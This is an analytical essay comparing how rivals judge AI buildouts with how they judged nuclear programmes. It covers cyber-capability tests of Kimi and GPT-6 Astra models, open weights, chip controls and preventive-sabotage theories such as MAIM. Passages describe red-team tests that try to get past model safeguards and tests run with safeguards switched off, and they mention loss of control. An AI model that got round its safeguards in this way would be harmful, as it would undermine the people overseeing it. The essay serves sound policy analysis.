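Public tests can calm fears about a new AI model. On 20 July 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) described American worries about Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Some analysts thought the model could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks. Three days later, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi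 K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). American officials did not have to rely on Moonshot for this result, because their own government had helped to run the test.

The earlier result was reassuring for about three months. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting software flaws, K3 solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81 per cent. The increase shows how quickly a result can go out of date, but because this test was different from the earlier one, it is not evidence that Moonshot had overtaken the American models.

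Chinese analysts have a harder job because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. They need accounts abroad, and the models on sale have safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests in tests that tried to get round its safeguards, and that the company sets stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. An analyst who tested hacking ability this way would mostly be measuring refusals. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) point out in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* that a small budget can also hide what a model can do with longer reasoning.

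Rivals can also read what companies publish. A system card, released with a model, describes how the developer tested the model's abilities and safeguards. Companies with publicly traded shares, such as Microsoft and Alibaba, have to report their revenue and capital spending. Lying to investors can lead to lawsuits or prosecution, so these figures deserve more trust than a minister's speech about leading in AI. But they are company-wide totals and rarely show which customers used which chips.

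### When a published test alarms people

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes a test in which OpenAI's models tried to break into a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, without human help. This result was bound to worry foreign governments. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed in all 12 runs only about one time in twenty, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate under these conditions is probably higher than that.

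Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes conditions that favoured the attacker. The network was small and had no real users, nobody was there to respond to the attack, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and it stressed that the results do not reflect public use.

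That last caveat should reassure the public more than it reassures a rival government. A Chinese official is probably worried about what American intelligence agencies can do, not ordinary ChatGPT customers, and the agencies might well get a version that refuses less. The lack of defenders and the configuration mistake are better reasons for calm because they would matter whoever was using the model.

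The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, made the result sound more dramatic by using the time of a single run, when the median was 15.4 hours. The article also quotes AISI's chief executive, who had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer". A foreign government might find his surprise more worrying than the score, since it suggests that even specialist testers are misjudging the pace of progress. Other published tests show limits as well as progress. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found large improvements over OpenAI's earlier model, but neither model solved any tasks in the hardest category.

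These results can increase the danger a rival sees, even though none of them is evidence of what the American government intends. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Washington would attempt a crippling cyberattack in a crisis. If the report raises the official's estimate of the attack's chance of success from 20 to 60 per cent, the danger the official sees rises from 2 to 6 per cent, with no change in their opinion of American intentions.

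People can also use test results to argue for a race. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranks American and Chinese models as cyber weapons and concludes that the United States must achieve "cyber overmatch". Booz Allen, a defence contractor, would profit from that policy. The paper also mentions reports that suspected Chinese actors used autonomous hacking tools against government organisations in another Asian country. If those reports are right, the attacks are much better evidence of hostile intent than a test score, because the attackers chose a target.

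### Weights that anyone can download

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The closest nuclear parallel is probably A. Q. Khan's theft of centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, which he took to Pakistan in the 1970s. Pakistan then needed years to build a working plant, whereas anyone who downloads Kimi gets a finished model.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 when compressed, according to 问舟 (2026), *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 18 of them just to hold the compressed model and perhaps two dozen to run it comfortably. Few individuals own that many, but almost any government could buy or rent them. A cluster of 100 H100s could run about four copies at once and needs only ordinary air conditioning, so satellite images of cooling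 towers don't help identify who can run the model.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot tried to make the release less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks on Moonshot's hacking test, against 81 per cent for the released model. This reduction is fairly small, and it may not last. Fine-tuning takes so little computing that a determined user could probably restore some of what Moonshot removed, and the company cannot recall the model.

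The comparison also shows that Moonshot had trained a model that was better at hacking than the one it released. A foreign government that tests the public weights is therefore testing the weaker version. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, warned at launch that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights came out. This slightly overstated the problem, because outsiders could already buy access, but they still cannot check the 90.5 per cent figure.

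A licence does not control who uses the weights either. The American company Meta prohibited military use in the terms for its open model Llama, but in 2024 the press reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted the model to process military intelligence.

Still, open release is some evidence that a government doesn't want to dominate others with AI, since a government that did would not normally let its companies give rivals their best work. But a company that is behind has a good commercial reason to release weights, because free models attract developers who might otherwise choose the leader. Its government may also allow the release only while other countries have the best models. I think open release is mildly reassuring about China's current aims but almost uninformative about what it would do with a clear lead.

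### How far behind the open models are

A free model's value to a rival depends on how far it is behind the best models on sale. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this gap using an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. He compared the date each open model's weights were released with the earlier date when a publicly available closed model first matched its score.

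| Open-weight model | Country | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 |

The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the leading open model and was 93 days behind. Even so, three months is a short wait for a free equivalent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, even with spies inside the American project.

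Other measures give different results. Willison reports that another Artificial Analysis index put K3.1 Pro behind only one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on launch day. 问舟 reports that it came thirteenth on a ranking of how well models did real users' tasks. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. His figures therefore show how long a rival has to wait for a model as good as an earlier public one, and the gap to the best unreleased model is probably longer.

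A short gap makes a lasting monopoly less likely, which should calm a government that fears domination. But it also means that terrorists and small hostile states get similar abilities within months, and a rival can worry about that without suspecting the developer of anything.

### Civilian revenue and peaceful purpose

Fuhrmann found no clear effect on disputes, but a large nuclear power programme makes an enrichment plant look less suspicious. Large AI sales might seem to do the same for data centres.

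Even for enrichment, the argument has a weakness, because a plant with a sound commercial purpose can also enrich uranium for many bombs. One large reactor needs roughly 100,000 to 120,000 SWU a year, enough for about twenty bombs at 5,400 SWU each. Inspectors have a chance of noticing that uranium is missing, however, because uranium in a bomb cannot also be in a reactor.

AI models have no such limit. A company can give the army a copy of its model without taking anything from its customers. Running the copy uses chips, but the army's requests could easily be a tiny share of all the requests the company handles. A $200 million military contract would be 0.4 per cent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales, but that percentage would not measure how much the military could do with the model.

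Revenue also fails the likelihood test, because a hostile government has good reason to let its companies make money too. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 per cent of large buildouts in countries without hostile aims earn a lot of civilian revenue, and 80 per cent of those in countries with hostile aims do. The likelihood ratio is 0.89, so seeing the revenue would reduce a 9 per cent suspicion of hostile aims to about 8 per cent. Revenue is more useful as a reminder that large data centres do not prove a military project.

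Pruet and colleagues add a historical reason for caution. Inventors developed the marine chronometer for commercial navigation, but it later helped European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. The paper also quotes Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, who thinks AI's effect on armed forces depends mostly on how well they absorb it. If he is right, a rival would learn more from watching soldiers train with AI than reading a company's accounts.

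### Commercial models in armed forces

The Pentagon has bought from most of the leading American developers. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI tools for national security work. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to its own AI portal, which already had Google's Gemini. All three share their names with chatbots that the public uses.

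The military and public versions may differ, however. The Intercept sued for records of the military's dealings with the four companies, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes those dealings as very close. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that, according to one document, the Pentagon wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates". Almost any army would ask for the same thing, though a Chinese reader could find the request sinister. A bomb disposal team, for example, has little use for a public chatbot that refuses to discuss explosives. The request is therefore weak evidence of aggression, though it gives good reason to think that tests of the public product can understate what the military has.

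Chinese arms makers also use commercial models. In February 2025 the state-owned manufacturer Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek's AI. DeepSeek's weights are public, so Norinco could have used them without DeepSeek's help. In January 2025 the United States restricted exports to another Chinese developer, Zhipu, which it accused of helping to modernise the Chinese military. Observers have to distinguish developers that work for the military from those whose models the military has only downloaded.

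### The company's intentions or the state's

Private owners can refuse a government, as Anthropic did early in 2026 when it would not drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that the Pentagon responded by moving its classified work to other suppliers, and that it had begun to deploy advanced models adapted for military use.

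A refusal like this protects a rival only if every capable supplier refuses. If four suppliers decide independently and each has a 50 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all four refuse is about 6 per cent. Open weights weaken this protection further, because an army that cannot find a willing supplier can download a slightly older model. For anyone worried about attack or coercion, the state's intentions therefore matter more than the company's.

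This applies in China too, probably more strongly. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work, and state bodies hold small stakes with special rights in units of some large internet companies. A Chinese company would find it much harder than Anthropic to refuse in public. But the difference is easy to exaggerate, since the order of June 2026 made Anthropic switch off two models for all its customers even though the American government did not own the company.

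The company's intentions matter more for other dangers, such as accidents and crime. Moonshot's managers seem to have decided what to remove from the training data, and outsiders have no evidence that Beijing decided for them. Companies also choose how well to protect their models from theft and how much to test them before release. A foreign government worried about these dangers should study the developer, even if it learns nothing about the army.

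Private ownership also makes state direction easier to see in the United States. Journalists can sue for the release of contracts, companies can complain about orders, and staff can talk to the press. Beijing can therefore read a lot about the Pentagon's plans, while Washington has much less information about what China's army asks of Moonshot or DeepSeek. Some of the difference in alarm between the two governments could reflect how much each country publishes.

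### Does openness make the nuclear comparison useless?

A critic could argue that the comparison is useless because nuclear analysts spent decades guessing at hidden capability, whereas anyone can buy an AI model and test it. A rival that also gets a free copy of a similar model within a few months would have little reason to fear being left behind. Much of this argument is right. A government that can download Kimi K3.1 Pro can test it directly and does not need to infer its abilities from physical signs such as cooling towers. No bomb programme ever gave its rivals comparable access.

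But in nuclear cases, uncertainty about intent was often a bigger problem than uncertainty about capability. In June 2025, governments knew roughly how many kilograms of 60 per cent enriched uranium Iran had, but still disagreed about whether it had decided to build a bomb. Similarly, a rival can measure an openly released AI model fairly well and still not know what the owner's government would do with it, or with the better model the company has not released.

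The comparison therefore still applies to intent, but some of the nuclear signs are weaker evidence when applied to AI. Companies want models that can find flaws in their own software, so a high score on a hacking test does not suggest a purpose the way Iran's enrichment of uranium to 60 per cent did.

Openness can also end quickly. If Beijing told all its developers to stop releasing weights, American officials would have a new sign to interpret, from the state rather than from a company's marketing. They might see the order as preparation for a military advantage. But Beijing might equally have decided, as Moonshot did on a smaller scale, that giving everyone good hacking tools was too risky.

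## How alarmed rivals act, from export controls to strikes

A government alarmed by a rival's programme can refuse to sell to it, steal from it, sabotage it or bomb it. Governments have done all four to nuclear programmes. In AI they have restricted chip sales and stolen secrets, but no state is publicly known to have attacked a data centre to stop a rival from developing AI. This suggests governments do not yet treat AI buildouts as latent weapons. They may also be holding back because the two countries with the largest buildouts both have nuclear weapons.

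### Six decisions about bombing

| Target | Attacker | Outcome | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel | Destroyed the Osirak reactor | Past wars, and one main site to hit |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel | Destroyed the al-Kibar reactor | One main site, not yet running |
| Iran, since June 2025 | Israel and the United States | Bombed enrichment plants and other sites | A large stock of 60 per cent uranium, and weakened air defences |
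| China, early 1960s | United States | Dropped | Military costs looked too high |
| China, 1969 | Soviet Union | Dropped | Disputed, but China had the bomb and Washington objected |
| Pakistan, 1982–87 | India, with Israeli help | Dropped | Fear of condemnation, and probably of war |

The number of sites matters because an attacker has to destroy enough of them to cause a real delay. Fuhrmann points out that Iraq and Syria each had a single chokepoint. He counted six important sites in Iran and thought an attack there was much less likely to succeed, but Israel and the United States attacked years later, in 2025.

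Governments that agree about the danger can still disagree about whether to bomb. In 2007 Israel's prime minister asked President George W. Bush to destroy the Syrian reactor. Bush thought the raid would be easy but would cause "severe blowback", so he refused, and Israel bombed the reactor alone. The Kennedy administration was alarmed enough about China's nuclear program to discuss using tactical nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs against it, but did neither.

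Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined in nine days later. The two countries went to war with Iran again in early 2026. In June 2026, ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites* (2026) described inspections as a key part of an interim deal to end the war. But Iran had just ruled out access to the sites bombed in 2025, according to Naharnet's *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect* (2026). *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026), from Iran's state-run PressTV, reported that the country's atomic chief said in August that inspectors would first need an approved protocol for wartime conditions.

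The strikes probably delayed an Iranian bomb, but they did not remove the uranium. The Jerusalem Post's *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites* estimated that retrieving and disposing of the 60 per cent material would take weeks, if not months. Before the attack, inspectors knew how much of it Iran had and where it was. Afterwards, Iran had fewer working centrifuges, but outsiders knew less about what was left. An attack on a data centre could have a similar result, because copies of its trained models would survive elsewhere and the owner would have good reason to rebuild in secret.

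### Chip controls that come and go

American export controls, which began in October 2022, are the clearest case of a government treating AI capacity as dangerous. Like the rules on selling enrichment equipment, they deny a rival the input that is hardest to make. But Washington has applied them much less consistently than governments normally apply controls on nuclear technology.

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with US export limits. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that the administration cleared them again three months later. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the much faster H200, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. The government would not have asked for a share of the sales if it had considered these chips comparable to weapon-grade uranium.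 By November 2026 Nvidia itself had stopped selling AI chips to China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

The latest change is stricter and targets the renting of advanced chips abroad, the gap described in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that overseas data centres providing significant computing power to Chinese firms would need licences (Inquisitr, *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips*, 2026). Companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises work by a chip research firm.

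The same firm estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If they were all H100s, at about 1.3 kilowatts each with cooling, that would be roughly 1.15 million chips. This is well above Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled by the end of 2025, but within its range. Officials might want tighter rules whatever they believe about China's intentions, because so many chips were getting past the existing ones.

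The new rule's timing makes it hard to read as a measure of alarm. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier after acknowledging an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of one of the larger smuggling cases. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) says the scandal stirred debate over whether the United States was doing enough to keep chips from China. Trump was also preparing for talks with Xi Jinping, as Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) notes. Pressure at home or a wish for bargaining power could explain the timing at least as well as anything Chinese developers had done.

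Nvidia's board reinstated Huang after 11 days. On 30 November the company said that firms renting out its chips would have to verify users' identities and locations, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). If the checks work, Washington will learn more about who uses American chips abroad. It currently has to estimate this from sales records and indictments.

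### China's replies

China has mostly answered with trade measures. In December 2024, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a day after the US tightened its chip rules. Manufacturers use these materials in electronics and weapons. In October 2025, China announced much wider controls on rare earths, with case-by-case review for buyers working on advanced chips or on AI with potential military uses. It suspended those controls for a year after Trump and Xi reached a truce.

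The mention of military AI shows that Chinese officials can treat foreign AI as a security matter. But both governments were willing to bargain over their controls, which would have been difficult if either had thought the other's AI was about to become a mortal threat. China has also discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's chips and pushed them towards domestic ones, which suggests that it fears dependence on foreign chips more than an attack.

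Espionage is also an ambiguous sign of a rival's intentions. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing more than 500 files about the company's AI computing systems while he secretly worked with two Chinese companies. Someone who steals a design usually wants to build it, so theft is better evidence of an effort to catch up than of a plan to destroy the original. The Soviet Union stole a great deal of information from the Manhattan Project and never attacked it. Spies can also find targets for a later attack, but outsiders seldom learn how a government used what its spies found.

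### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The day after the United States and Israel opened their 2026 war on Iran, Iranian drones attacked American data centres in the Gulf. MSN's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reports that Amazon sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline more than six months later. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some customers lost data permanently. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit Amazon's main Bahrain hub again, this time with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*.

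These were attacks on data centres, but probably not on AI capability. Amazon's sites stored files and ran software for banks, shops and governments, and nobody has suggested they were training a leading AI model. Iran gave a military reason for hitting the Bahrain site. It was already at war and chose targets within range of its drones, while the largest American AI clusters are in the United States.

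The best nuclear parallel to the Amazon strikes is Iraq's bombing of Iran's unfinished Bushehr power station in the 1980s, which Fuhrmann describes as part of a wider campaign against economic and industrial targets. A dataset that counted those raids as strikes against an Iranian bomb would overstate how much Iraq feared the reactor, and counting the Amazon strikes as attacks on AI would be the same mistake.

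The strikes may still slow an AI buildout. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of the planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and eventually to take a fifth of its capacity, but by mid-September it had not signed a lease. The Emirates are considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. If they build them, foreign analysts will have another innocent explanation for a buried data centre.

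### Four beliefs that make an attack tempting

Rivals' behaviour so far shows only how they act given the AI systems that exist now. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines what leaders might do if they expected AGI. The newsletter Import AI quotes the paper's four variables from the version RAND published.

A country's leaders have more reason to attack a rival that is about to gain a lot of power quickly and keep it. Burdette and Demelash find that the danger of an attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever gets there first. Rapid change would leave them no time to arm or find allies, while if they could catch up in a year, they would have little reason to risk a war.

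Rivals consider how well an attack would work. Israel could set back Iraq's nuclear program by destroying one reactor. An attack on an AI program is less attractive if the owner has many sites, can rebuild quickly or has already copied its best model elsewhere.

A state considering an attack has to weigh retaliation, sanctions, lost trade and the chance that a limited raid becomes a large war. These risks explain most of the restraint in the table above.

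A leader who expects a rival to attack, or to use its new strength to make excessive demands, may prefer to fight early. That reason doesn't apply to a leader who expects to live peacefully with a stronger neighbour, as Canada does.

In a rough version of the framework, an attack looks worthwhile when

chance of hostile use × loss if it happens × chance the attack prevents it > cost of the attack

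Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader rates the harm from a rival's hostile use at 100 and the harm from attacking at 20. If hostile use has a 30 per cent chance and the attack has a 20 per cent chance of preventing it, the expected benefit is 6 and the leader should hold back. If those chances are 90 and 50 per cent, the expected benefit is 45, which favours attacking. No single variable decides the matter. Even a leader certain of the rival's hostility should hold back if the attack had less than a 20 per cent chance of working.

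The published version of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low, but that a state with a monopoly on AGI is more likely to attack to preserve it than a state without AGI is to attack to prevent one. Most discussion assumes the reverse, that a frightened China would strike a leading United States. But the leading state would know from its own experience what AGI could do and might have better weapons, while a state that is behind would have to attack a stronger rival based on a forecast.

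RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* points out that uncertainty about that forecast could push leaders to fear the worst and act early, or to refuse to risk a war over something vague and distant. At present, the beliefs that Burdette and Demelash consider most dangerous seem more common in Washington than among Chinese experts. Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, while the Chinese experts mostly expect gradual change.

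### The case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They expect superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, to threaten every country that does not control it, because its owner could dominate rivals or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have reason to disable a superintelligence project before it succeeds, and a country that knows this has reason not to attempt one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

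"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the default, not just a proposal, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. States could start with covert interference and escalate to open attacks on data centres. To keep this stable, the paper recommends that governments make the steps of escalation clear, build large data centres away from cities and share enough information to avoid attacking by mistake.

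Covert action against a rival's programme has nuclear precedents. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's programme and cyberattacks on Iran's and North Korea's. It adds that a stable arrangement would require each side to see what the other was doing and be able to stop it. None of the three precedents met that condition, because in each case only one side was sabotaging the other's programme.

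In Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the argument becomes three claims, here with the United States in the lead:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent likely).
2. If so, China acts against American AI and delays it by at least six months (60 per cent).
3. If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

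Multiplying these percentages gives about 25 per cent. They are personal judgements, and lowering or raising each by ten points would change the result to 15 or 39 per cent. Even so, someone can think every step is more likely than not and still expect the whole argument to fail.

### No obvious moment to attack

An attacker can time a strike on a nuclear programme by a test or a shipment of fuel to a reactor. AI has no such obvious threshold, according to *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), which criticised MAIM soon after it appeared. Mazarr has since restated this view, and he expects superintelligence to come from many small steps and to reach some fields well before others. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) asks whether the ambiguous period before AGI might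 be the most dangerous.

Poor intelligence makes the problem worse. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead, and that spies would raise the alarm in 80 per cent of the years when this is true and 10 per cent of the years when it is not. They would raise a correct alarm in 4 per cent of all years and a false one in 9.5 per cent, so a government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about seven times in ten.

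Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot one down, but it would probably be more aggressive if it knew that nobody would shoot. A state could also begin with minor sabotage and let its rival infer what the state would not tolerate. This is a good answer about deterrence, but it gives little help to a government deciding whether this month's training run justifies the next step.

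### How long sabotage would last

Mazarr and his colleagues also doubt that an attacker could do enough damage, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks computing power is still centralised enough to be vulnerable, but accepts that owners could move it underground or spread training across many sites.

The growth of the industry gives a rough idea of the delay. If a country's stock of compute doubles every nine months and deliveries of new chips continue as planned, the time it needs to get back to its old total is

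months to recover = 9 × log₂(1 + share destroyed)

Losing half its compute would set the country back about five months, and losing 90 per cent about eight. The real delay would be longer, because new chips need buildings and power, and the attacker could strike again. But a single successful attack might well fail Delaney's six-month test, and it would leave the victim far more hostile.

Better defences against sabotage could make deterrence less stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence over a race, warns that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage covertly, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would depend only on threats of missile attack and become dangerously unstable. A government that had relied on covert sabotage would then have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

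In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and prepare to counter other countries' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr also favours resilience, and thinks Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is based on a misreading of the Cold War. Peace then depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on a readiness to attack first.

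### Targets with nuclear weapons

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter attacks on nuclear sites, but they studied only targets without nuclear weapons. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 could have fired missiles at Israel or supported terrorism, but could not have destroyed its cities. China and the United States could destroy each other's cities, so the finding may not apply to attacks on their data centres.

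The finding is also weaker than it sounds. Fuhrmann notes that many of the cost factors were statistically insignificant, but with so few cases, that does not show that costs had no effect. The data also would not capture fear of retaliation, like fear of condemnation, if it stopped a raid only at the last minute. Yet Fuhrmann himself says that fear of the military costs was part of the reason the United States did not bomb China or North Korea.

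*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the effect of nuclear retaliation into a formula. A state gains from striking first only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

where π is the chance that the strike disables the rival's nuclear weapons, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the up-front cost. Take D as 100 and I as 1. If the strike has a 90 per cent chance of working, the prize has to be worth about 12. If the chance is 10 per cent, it has to be worth 910.

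The paper argues that a race to AGI lacks this protection, because the winner will be so dominant that the loser cannot retaliate. That might be true after one side has won, but a country that bombs data centres to prevent a win would be attacking a rival whose nuclear missiles still work, and the bombing would not disable them. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could neutralise a large arsenal, since dozens of warheads might survive.

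The few cases of governments considering attacks on nuclear-armed states fit this reasoning. Fuhrmann lists American calls to strike the Soviet Union in the 1950s, Soviet plans against China in 1969, Libya's wish to hit Israel's Dimona reactor after the Osirak raid, and the missiles Iraq fired at Dimona in 1991. Only Iraq attacked, and it was already at war. Ukraine was also at war when it bombed Russian nuclear-capable aircraft in June 2025. Nuclear weapons seem to deter surprise attacks in peacetime much more than further attacks in a war already under way. Delaney similarly argues that strikes on American data centres would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan.

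### Sabotage as a game

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by RAND in June 2026, gives a more formal analysis. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which each side does better by acting selfishly even though both would gain from cooperating. The payoffs below are invented, with the American payoff first.

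| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In Root's basic game, the United States and China each get one point more by sabotaging, whatever the other does. Both therefore sabotage and get 2 points each, although they would have got 3 each if neither had. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because players who expect to meet again usually find it easier to cooperate.

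Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes risks that both countries share, such as misuse or loss of control. If any sabotage makes a disaster more likely and lowers each side's payoff by 2 points, a country that sabotages a cooperative rival gets 2 instead of 4, so it does better to cooperate and keep its 3. But if it expects the rival to sabotage, it still does better to sabotage too, getting 0 rather than −1, so a deal requires each side to believe that the other will keep it.

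The game also assumes that sabotage benefits the attacker. If the victim could retaliate heavily, the 4 in the table might be a large negative number, and the dilemma would disappear. The United States and China have so far behaved more as if heavy retaliation were possible. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents an earlier RAND model that leaves out sabotage and covers only whether countries would speed up their own work. In that model, they speed up when the advantage of being first outweighs the extra risk. This is closer than sabotage to what both governments are doing now.

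RAND has also run crisis exercises, but they are little help in predicting an attack on a rival's buildout. Predd's *Infinite Potential* describes a series called "Day After AGI" that includes a scenario about a robot insurgency. That scenario tests how people respond once AI itself has become a danger, while a government watching a rival's data centres has to decide much earlier and with less evidence. Players in any exercise also know they face no real retaliation, so they may be readier to order a strike than a real president would be.
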